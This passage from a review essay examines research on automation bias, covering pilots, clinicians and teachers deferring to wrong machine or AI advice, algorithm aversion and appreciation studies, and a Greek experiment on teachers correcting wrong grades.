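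Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly half followed five or six of them, and only one student followed none. (Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events, but the averages put that at 59%, so the 65% appears to be the commission rate, repeated by mistake.) The unaided group never received these instructions, so it provides no comparison for commission errors.

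In the 1999 article, students with the aid got 88.67 of 100 events right on average, and students without it got 83.68. The abstract describes the unaided group as outperforming the aided group, but that was true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students got 83.03 right with it and 71.85 without it, a gain of about 13 percentage points. On the other 12, they got about 5.6 right with the aid and 11.8 without it, calculated from the same averages, a loss of about 52 points. If those gains and losses held at other error rates, students would do worse with the aid than without it once it failed on more than about one event in five. This estimate is rough because people might watch a less reliable aid more closely.

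Students with the aid kept the plane on target no more accurately than those without it, and found the experiment no easier. Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds, as did those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map.

### Did they look at the gauges?

Skitka's scenario studies tested whether people who follow a wrong instruction discount the contrary evidence or never look at it. In one study, 70 students imagined piloting a plane after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the computer's stated reliability, the gauges' stated reliability, and the distance to the nearest airport.

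Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no general preference for the computer. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and were equally likely to follow either when the two were equally reliable. In a similar study, 69 other students had to decide whether to stop a car when its computer and its gauges disagreed, and the average was −0.01.

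Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they did not check them, which fits the attention account of automation bias. The student scenarios, however, lacked the conditions under which that account predicts bias. Students had no competing tasks, and they knew the reliability of every source as a percentage, which a pilot or a teacher rarely does. In the plane scenario, the average also combined one cluster of students who leaned towards the computer with another who leaned about as far towards the gauges.

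### A pooled estimate

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the evidence across several fields, with a focus on health care. They retrieved 13,821 papers and included 74. Their pooled estimate, as Ethical Psychology's *Automation bias* (2026) reports it, is that wrong advice from a clinical decision aid increases the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. (Rosbach and colleagues credit the same figure to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera.)

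This increase is relative, so if people without an aid would make 20 wrong decisions in 100, a 26% increase means about 25. The increase was much larger among Skitka's students, who went from missing 3% of events to missing 41%, but the error rates without an aid were very different. Almost anyone watching a gauge will see it go into the red, whereas doctors get many diagnoses wrong without an aid.

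The pooled figure also combines rather different kinds of evidence. In the doctoral thesis that includes the review, Goddard notes that few researchers had set out to measure automation bias. Evidence of it often came from secondary findings, and could disappear when researchers averaged results over good and bad advice. Measures of reliance also varied too much to combine easily. The 26% is therefore better evidence that wrong advice does harm than of how much harm it would do in a particular setting, such as a school.

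### Mammograms and tumour cells

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. For each image, they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

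| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

These differences between right and wrong suggestions are large, but the experiment had no condition without suggestions, so it is unknown how much of each difference came from wrong suggestions doing harm and how much from right ones helping. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 45 points and right suggestions raised it by 15.

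According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, these figures cannot be applied directly to practice, partly because the researchers simulated the AI. However, the simulation also means that the results do not depend on what AI could do in 2023. The 30% error rate is high, and it is hard to guess how a lower one would change the result. Radiologists might lose less overall because they would meet fewer errors, but they would also have less reason to check a system that is almost always right.

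A later mammography study tracked radiologists' eye movements. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's suggestion missed the cancer. Readers also fixated less often and for less time in those cases. The missed cancers are omission errors, and the eye movements suggest they happened partly because the radiologists searched less carefully.

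In the pathology experiment described in the previous section, Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias separately from anchoring, the weight experts gave the AI's estimate whether it was right or wrong. The experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. Under the limit, wrong AI estimates did not overturn right answers more often, but when they did, the experts' answers were further from the truth. Anchoring was also stronger. Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results, with people relying on automation more in some and less in others.

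Hurried experts should not necessarily work without the AI, because time pressure also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI's help reduced that harm. They relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and on average they were right to accept its help.

### Doctors and language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make wrong advice harder to spot than a wrong number. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure automation bias among doctors who consult a language model. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they chose. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions either without errors or with deliberate, clinically significant ones.

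About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Letting doctors choose whether to ask for advice makes the trial more realistic than one that shows advice to everyone. As in the mammography experiment, however, the trial compared good advice with bad advice, so the gap in scores includes the lost benefit of good advice as well as any harm from bad advice.

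*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were with no support.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measured both effects in the same 46 doctors, who answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. Changes that improved an answer outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. Doctors adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted its answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

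The relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance from the previous section add up to about 129%. The sum is well above 100%, so these doctors had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they still gave up about a third of the right answers that the model contradicted, and the average improvement in accuracy does not show that loss.

### Whether expertise protects people

Trained professionals also follow wrong automated advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system reported a false engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

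*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that complacency affects novices and experts alike and that simple practice does not eliminate it. The newer medical studies are slightly more encouraging. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more images correctly than their colleagues did, though still fewer than half, and moderate experience made little difference. The pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident when working alone.

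Some of this protection may come from experts taking less notice of advice in general. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggested diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less-experienced doctors but not that of specialists. This is reasonable, because people whose own judgements are accurate have less to gain from advice. But it also means that an expert who resists a wrong suggestion may not have recognised it as wrong, and may have resisted a correct one just as firmly.

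Confidence is also hard to interpret. Pathologists who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, whereas those who were more confident when working alone relied on it less. The AI's estimate may have made pathologists feel sure of an answer they had partly taken from it. But this is only a correlation, so feeling confident could equally have led them to rely on the AI.

### What reduced the errors and what did not

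Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explaining an AI's advice may make the system more acceptable to people but often does not make their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti thought that getting people to verify the advice was more promising.

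Their review covers journal articles on automation bias or over-reliance, and excludes preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on human-computer interaction appears. Even so, their doubts about explanations fit the evidence from individual experiments.

In the study of 46 doctors, participants were more likely to adopt right advice when the language model's answer came with a supporting citation (77% compared with 34%), but their resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%. The two rates add up to 126% without citations and 112% with them, so citations seem to have made doctors more compliant but no more discerning. The researchers sorted answers by whether they had supporting citations, and answers with citations may have differed in other ways too.

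Telling people to verify an aid's advice has had mixed results. Skitka ran a second flight experiment with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Skitka told some only that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could.

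Learning about the bias helped, but students who had done so still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Neither a prompt to "verify" beside each instruction nor a second crew member made a difference. None of Skitka's interventions reduced omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it. That may be because training gives people a reason to question an instruction, but nothing reminds them to look when the aid gives no alert.

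People may learn more from experiencing an automated system's failures than from being warned about them. Goddard's thesis describes a 2008 study by Bahner in which participants encountered rare failures of an automated system during training. Afterwards they were less complacent and cross-checked its advice more. General education about AI seems a weaker safeguard. All 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme, and planted errors still lowered their scores. However, the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the programme reduced the effect of the errors.

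The evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. Accountability had no significant effect in the experiment with professional pilots described earlier. Goddard's thesis cites a 2008 experiment in which 118 auditors relied more on a decision aid when the risk of litigation was high. When the risk of poor internal controls was also high, the auditors became less confident in their own judgements and relied on the aid even more, because following it seemed easier to defend in court.

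The auditors' behaviour fits the idea that people sometimes defer to protect themselves from blame. Whether they defer may depend on what they have to answer for. Someone who must justify the accuracy of a decision has a reason to check the machine's advice, but someone who expects to defend the decision to a critic may prefer one that matches the advice.

Making people decide before they see the advice has clearer benefits, although the previous section described studies in which it helped little or led experts to neglect good advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that doctors and laypeople both deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Doctors deferred particularly strongly when the model's explanation came first. In marking, however, a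 teacher who has to mark every script before seeing the AI's score saves no time on the first reading, and saving that time is often the reason for having an AI grader.

Another approach is to show people when to doubt the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 doctors with training in AI six cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. A randomly chosen half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

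This is one of the more promising results, but it is unclear what the doctors learned to do. The ratings came from three other language models, so the traffic light was also automated advice. Some doctors may have checked ChatGPT's reasoning more carefully when the light was red, while others may have just followed the light. Both responses would produce similar scores until the models shared an error and the light stayed green.

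### The missing human adviser

None of these experiments included a person who gave the same wrong advice as the machine, so the errors may reflect deference to any adviser who seems competent. The students in Skitka's simulator might also have stopped watching the gauges if a fellow student had been calling out the events, and might have pressed the wrong button when that student made a mistake. The second experiment, which used pairs, did not test this because the co-pilot helped monitor the flight and did not give instructions. The scenario studies did not test it either, because they compared a computer with gauges, not with a person.

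The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment might have done just as badly, or worse, if the researchers had presented the same 12 wrong categories as a senior colleague's opinions.

To test whether people defer more to an AI than to a person, an experiment needs to include both kinds of adviser. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk, and they put the usual movement towards outside advice at about 30%. The difference may not be due to the AI, because the tasks, the participants and the quality of the advice also differed. The general practitioners may also have had good reason to think that an algorithm estimates cancer risk better than they do.

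## Experiments that label the same advice as human or machine

Label experiments test directly whether people defer to machines more than to people. In an early one, *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) had 84 people read advice with the same reasoning, attributed either to a human adviser or to an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. People judged the expert system more objective and rational. According to Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, participants also agreed more with an argument when they thought a computer had produced it.

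*User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999) used a theory of persuasion to explain why people accept wrong advice from a computer. The theory distinguishes people who weigh an argument from people who rely on cues such as who is making it. Logg and colleagues report that participants still preferred the computer after seeing it make mistakes, although the best-known study on the subject found the opposite.

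### Losing confidence after seeing errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In one, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real former students had done, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, earning a dollar for each prediction that was close enough.

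Before choosing, each participant saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results, made 15 predictions and saw how they had done, did both, or did neither. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it, even though people's predictions about students were 15% to 29% further off than the model's. The effect also appeared when the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice the model's, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions.

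Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's and the human's predictions saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose the model.

Participants also rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own predictions fell from 2.70 to 2.47 after they had seen their own errors, a drop that could be due to chance. Seeing the model perform reduced confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform led to a reliable drop in confidence in the human in only one.

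Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people tolerate errors from a person better than errors from an algorithm. Their data also suggest that people expected far too much of the algorithm to begin with. In the largest airline study, participants who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. After seeing only the model's predictions, people expected about 15, which was still too high. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified.

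Participants' estimates of the model's average error on the same task lead to a different conclusion. Those who had seen no predictions expected it to miss by 5.1 places on average, and the actual figure was 4.3. Those who had seen how both the model and they themselves performed expected 6.5. Seeing the model's errors had made them more realistic about how often it was exactly right but less realistic about its average error. Whether these participants overtrusted the model therefore depends on whether accuracy means exact hits or average error.

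Participants who had watched both the model and the human perform still expected the model's estimates to be off by less than their own (6.5 places against 8.3), so many of those who bet on themselves did not think the model was worse. People who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly chose the human. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

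These studies show that people reject a better machine adviser after seeing it make mistakes. They were not strictly label experiments, because the human and the model made different predictions, so they cannot show how people would have treated identical advice.

### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg and colleagues thought other researchers had misread the 2015 study as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general, when participants who had seen no errors mostly preferred the model or were indifferent. To test directly whether people distrust algorithms, they used the judge-advisor system and labeled the same number as coming from either an algorithm or people.

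| Task | The human source in the label | Weight on the algorithm's advice | Weight on the human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight from a photograph (202 people) | The average of past participants | 45% | 30% |
| Predicting songs' places in the charts (215 people) | The combined guesses of 275 people | 37% | 21% |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive (286 people) | 48 people | 38% | 26% |
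| Guessing the man's weight again (102 people) | One other participant | 50% | 35% |

People gave the algorithm's advice between 12 and 16 percentage points more weight than the same advice labeled as human. The weight-guessing results in the first row are the most convincing, because the two labels described almost the same thing. One said that an algorithm had run calculations on past participants' estimates, and the other said that the number was the average of those estimates. The fourth row is weaker evidence that people prefer machines in themselves, because participants told only that the advice came from "an algorithm" or from one other participant could reasonably guess that the algorithm was better.

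Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics, most of whom they reached through a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected participants to give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithmic advice, but participants had given it 12 points less.

People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's without overtrusting it. In the weight-guessing task, the advice was 163 pounds and the man weighed 164, so people who moved further towards it became more accurate. In another experiment, 671 people were told that their advice came either from one person picked at random from a group of 314 or from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. If the participant and the 314 people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight is 50% on one person's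 estimate and nearly 100% on the average of all 314. Participants gave the single person 24% and the algorithm 34%, which fell short of these best weights by 26 and about 66 percentage points.

Logg and colleagues also asked 226 people what an algorithm is. The most common kind of answer, from 42% of them, described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People who prefer a calculation to a stranger's guess about a man's weight may not prefer a language model's opinion of an essay to a colleague's.

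### Public decisions and selective adherence

The human advisers in Logg and colleagues' experiments were ordinary participants, but someone checking a decision in a school or government office would normally compare the machine with a trained colleague. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc made this comparison in experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands, published in 2023.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in the comparative sense, meaning that people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert despite warning signs. In their first study, 605 participants received a prediction of how well school teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. For some, the prediction came from an algorithm, and for others from a human expert. They found no evidence of this bias in either this study or a second one with 904 people.

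A result like this counts against the idea that the word "algorithm" makes people set aside contrary evidence they would otherwise have used. It does not prove that the two advisers had exactly equal influence, or that participants used the prediction well.

The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between the algorithm's and the human expert's predictions either.

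Selective adherence can make the results unfair even if the algorithm errs equally often for every group. Suppose it wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. If reviewers overrule 50 of the errors about majority teachers but only 30 of those about minority teachers, 50 majority teachers and 70 minority teachers are still harmed. The reviewers would have introduced this difference, and an overall rate of deference would not reveal it because it averages the two groups.

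In a third study, 1,345 Dutch civil servants also followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but they showed no selective adherence. The study took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in training and experience, so the scandal may not be the reason.

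In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing, police officers in the Netherlands trusted and followed the AI's recommendations when these agreed with their own professional judgement. Explanations of the recommendations made no difference. An officer who follows only advice they already agree with will catch some of the system's mistakes, but will also reject correct advice that challenges a prejudice.

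Both experiments suggest that a teacher might more readily accept an AI's low mark for a pupil they already expect little from, though neither tested this.

### Cadets and civilians

The most recent of these experiments, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), used a military task. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians, all aged 25 or under, had attended university and came from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults.

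Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most of their answers, a teammate made a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

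| | AI adviser | Human adviser | Extensively tested adviser | Adviser still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians who changed their answer | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Cadets who changed their answer | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

The AI label had little effect in either group, and the small differences could be due to chance. Cadets responded to how well tested the adviser was, which is a better reason to follow advice than whether it comes from a machine, while civilians responded to neither the testing nor the label. The paper's summary tables give overall rates of 23% for civilians and 14% for cadets, about twice the rates in the text, so the comparisons between conditions are safer to rely on than the rates themselves.

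The differences between conditions were statistically significant in the full sample of 9,000 adults, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see an overall leaning towards automation. There may well be a small preference for the AI that 702 people are too few to detect. A gap of about one percentage point would matter to an army that makes thousands of such decisions, but it is much smaller than the gaps Logg and colleagues found.

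The paper's main finding is about how often people switched to a wrong recommendation from the AI. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed all the necessary features, civilians did so in 9.0% of the trials with AI advice and cadets in 3.9%. About half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, so civilians made this mistake in roughly 18% of the trials where it was possible, and cadets in roughly 8%. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin did not make the same comparison for wrong advice from the human analyst, so we can't tell from these rates whether either group overtrusted the AI relative to a person.

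They also report that people in both groups rejected right advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This seems to be a mistake. If half of the advice was right, 45% of all trials means that people rejected about 90% of the right advice. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them should already have had the right answer. The count probably includes people who kept their first answer because the AI agreed with it, and so treats agreement as aversion. Schemmer and colleagues raised this problem with measures that ignore the first judgement.

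The difference between cadets and civilians is also hard to attribute to military training. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The civilians also got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing between two options, which gave them good reason to take advice. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other factors, but an adjustment cannot remove every difference between an army academy and the general public.

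### Whether people have seen the adviser fail

Whether participants had seen the algorithm make errors explains much of the conflict between Dietvorst's and Logg's findings. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants didn't learn how accurate the advice was until they had finished. Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing participants any predictions. When asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves. The two sets of findings are consistent if people start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply when it errs.

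Dijkstra's 1999 result, in which people kept agreeing with a computer that had made mistakes, does not fit the later findings. The later researchers showed people a run of predictions with the true answer beside each, which makes errors obvious. People who have to work out for themselves that an argument is wrong may not notice, or may notice and blame their own reasoning. This explanation is a guess, but it matters for marking. A teacher who uses an AI grader for a spelling test will see its errors easily and may quickly lose confidence in it. Essays have no true mark to check against, so the grader's errors could leave the teacher's first impression of it unchanged.

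### What kind of task it is

In *AI aversion or appreciation*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the dispute with a meta-analysis of 163 studies and more than 82,000 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to humans only if the AI seems more capable than a person at the task and the task does not seem to need a personal approach. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, a group of coders rated each task on both conditions. The table gives the average preference in each of the four resulting categories, with outliers removed.

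| How the task seems to people | Average preference for AI (*d*) | Range expected for 80% of new studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal approach unnecessary | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| AI more capable, personal approach needed | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| AI less capable, personal approach needed | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| AI less capable, personal approach unnecessary | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

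The measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between responses to AI and to humans, divided by the typical spread of responses. Positive values mean people favoured the AI, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People slightly preferred the AI in one category and more strongly preferred humans in the other three. About a quarter of the results fell into the category where people preferred the AI, but this share depends on which tasks researchers chose to study.

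The framework predicts average preferences better than preferences for any particular task. In three of the four categories, the range of effects expected in new studies includes zero, so knowing only a task's category is not enough to predict confidently whether people will prefer AI or humans. Some of the explanation is also nearly circular, since people would be expected to prefer AI for tasks they think it does better. In the supplement to the meta-analysis, Qin and colleagues sorted tasks by how much logical analysis they required and found that this did not predict a preference for AI. The machine heuristic implies that people will prefer AI wherever work looks mechanical, but this result suggests that it is not enough for a task to look analytical.

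On average, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student as an individual and at finding underappreciated candidates, but that the model was better at weighing information consistently. When the task was about states instead of students, participants didn't think people had an advantage in treating each case individually.

All the articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, when few people had used a chatbot that could write an essay or comment on one. People's ideas of what AI does better than humans have probably changed since then, and tasks may have moved from one category to another.

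### Expertise, and who the human is

Logg and colleagues also gave four tasks to 301 online participants and 70 professionals who worked on national security for the US government. The tasks were the weight guess and three forecasts, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. Online participants relied more on the algorithm's advice than on the human advice, while the professionals relied very little on either.

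Expertise therefore reduced the preference for the machine mostly by making people ignore advice. This made the professionals less accurate. They did about as well as the online participants when given human advice, but worse when given the algorithm's advice. The comparison used only three forecasts, and the professionals differed from the online participants in other ways too: 67 of the 70 were men, and they were seven years older on average. The result agrees with the pathology and mammography experiments described earlier, in which more experienced people relied less on an AI.

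Most of these experiments focus more on the participant's own expertise than on the human adviser's, but the adviser's may matter as much. People favoured the algorithm over an average of amateurs, a crowd or a single stranger. They did not favour it over a human expert in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's studies, and barely did over a human analyst in the aircraft task. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave more weight to human input than to an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues point out that comparisons between an algorithm and a doctor are hard to interpret, because nobody has established how much weight a single expert deserves. A participant who prefers the doctor may think, perhaps correctly, that the doctor knows more.

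Experiments with strangers as advisers therefore probably exaggerate how much teachers would favour an AI over an experienced colleague.

### Taking advice and stating a preference

The experiments also measured different things. Dijkstra and colleagues asked people for their opinions of the adviser. Dietvorst and colleagues made people tie their whole bonus to one source, and Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advised number. The meta-analysis combines behaviour with attitudes, including reactions to automated job interviews, news stories and restaurant service, where there is often no advice to follow.

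These measures can disagree about the same person. Someone who puts 45% of the weight on an algorithm's estimate and 55% on their own gives the algorithm a lot of influence for an adviser. But if they had to let one source decide everything, they might well choose themselves, and a researcher would record this slight preference for their own judgment as a rejection of the algorithm.

People may also act against their stated opinions. The Greek teachers deferred more to the source they rated lower, while many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought the model was more accurate but bet on themselves. Surveys of people's opinions of AI are therefore weak evidence of whether they will follow its advice.

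### Whether the general claim holds

People do not always overtrust machines relative to humans. Labeling advice as a machine's rather than an expert's or analyst's has made little or no detectable difference. People who have watched a machine err often turn to a less accurate person instead. In the meta-analysis, people preferred a human for most tasks.

There is good evidence that laypeople who have seen neither adviser make a mistake give more weight to a numerical estimate from an algorithm than to the same estimate from ordinary people. This is overtrust only if the algorithm doesn't deserve the extra weight. In Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing task, the algorithm deserved even more weight than people gave it.

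Machine errors can still do harm, but if trained people follow an AI and an expert equally often, faith in machines is not the main problem. Making advice from any source easier to check would then help more than reducing trust in machines.

Whether teachers would rely more on human or machine advice is hard to predict from these experiments. Teachers' expertise should make them discount all advice, and the alternative to an AI grader is usually a competent colleague, which should reduce any preference for the machine. But teachers rarely learn an essay's true mark, so they may never see the errors that would lower their confidence in the AI grader.

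## A randomised experiment with teachers correcting wrong grades

Most label experiments have compared advice from a machine with advice from strangers, on tasks such as guessing a man's weight. Goulas and colleagues tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece, and the human adviser was one of the teacher's own colleagues. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with a wrong mark already on it and decided what mark it should have.

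### The task

Goulas and colleagues invited teachers through official school e-mail lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and donated €0.50 to charity for every completed questionnaire. The median teacher finished in 7.2 minutes. Teachers first marked a sample exercise out of ten, which showed how generously they tended to mark. The survey software then randomly assigned each teacher one of four versions of a second exercise in their own field: mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek.

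The second exercise had five answers, with a list stating whether each was correct. It also showed a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. In the harsh scenario, the pupil had four answers right and deserved 8, so the suggested mark was three points too low. In the lenient scenario, the pupil had one answer right and deserved 2, so the mark was three points too high.

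A panel of three educators, a psychologist and a communication specialist wrote the scenarios, so the grade of 5 did not come from an AI. Goulas and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4o mark exercises to check that its mistakes looked similar to those in the scenarios.

The main outcome was the fairness gap, the absolute difference between the mark a teacher gives and the mark the work deserves:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

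A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3 in either scenario. If the work deserves an 8, a teacher who gives it a 7 or a 9 has a gap of 1.

The check was unusually easy because teachers had the evidence in view and no competing task, so the attention account of automation bias predicts very little deference. Fear of blame is an unlikely reason for leaving the mark unchanged, because the pupil was hypothetical.

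### How much of the error survived

| | Harsh scenario (5 for work worth 8) | Lenient scenario (5 for work worth 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 677 | 662 |
| Average fairness gap, colleague's label | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average fairness gap, AI label | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Share of the 3-point error remaining, colleague's label | 46% | 64% |
| Share of the 3-point error remaining, AI label | 53% | 60% |
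| Raw difference (AI minus colleague) | 0.200 | −0.117 |
| Difference adjusted for subject and county (95% interval) | 0.264 (0.039 to 0.490) | −0.116 (−0.639 to 0.406) |
| Difference also adjusted for teachers' characteristics (95% interval) | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

(The article's text gives slightly different averages from its results table, as the technology site Silicon Canals noticed. The figures above are the table's, and no conclusion depends on the choice.)

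In the harsh scenario, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 still gave final marks about 1.4 points away from the fair mark, even with the evidence on the screen. Attributing the 5 to an AI widened that gap by 0.2 points, so most of the unfairness would have been there without any AI.

The 1.4 points may not all be due to anchoring. Every teacher saw a 5, so we don't know what they would have given without seeing a grade, and some might have given less than 8 anyway. Goulas and colleagues count each of the five answers as two points, but a teacher might weight them differently. For example, if the one wrong answer was to the hardest question, a teacher who thought that question deserved four of the ten points would give 6, a gap of 2 without any deference. This weakens the 46% as a measure of deference. It matters much less for the difference between the labels, because both groups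 marked the same work.

The averages also don't show how many teachers left the 5 unchanged. A gap of 1.384 could mean that nearly half left it and the rest gave 8, or that everyone gave between 6 and 7. Goulas and colleagues say that the marks cluster at the "benchmark grade" and take this as a sign of strong anchoring. Elsewhere in the article, though, "benchmark" means the fair mark, so teachers clustered at 8 and 2 would have corrected the grade.

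Teachers corrected the lenient mark less than the harsh one, and at least 60% of the error remained whether the mark was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. Goulas and colleagues write that scepticism about a lenient AI led teachers to "fully close the gap", but 1.8 points of the 3-point fairness gap remained. The phrase may refer to the difference between the AI and colleague labels, which could be zero. Silicon Canals suggests that teachers corrected the lenient mark less because they tend to raise marks, which brings a 5 closer to a deserved 8 but further from a deserved 2.

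### From 14% to 22%

Goulas and colleagues report that the gap in the harsh scenario was 22% larger under the AI label. In the raw averages, it was 14% larger (0.200 divided by 1.384). Adjusting for the teacher's subject and county raises the difference from 0.200 to 0.264, or 19%. Also adjusting for gender, age, education, experience and usual generosity, among other things, raises it to 0.300, or the reported 22%.

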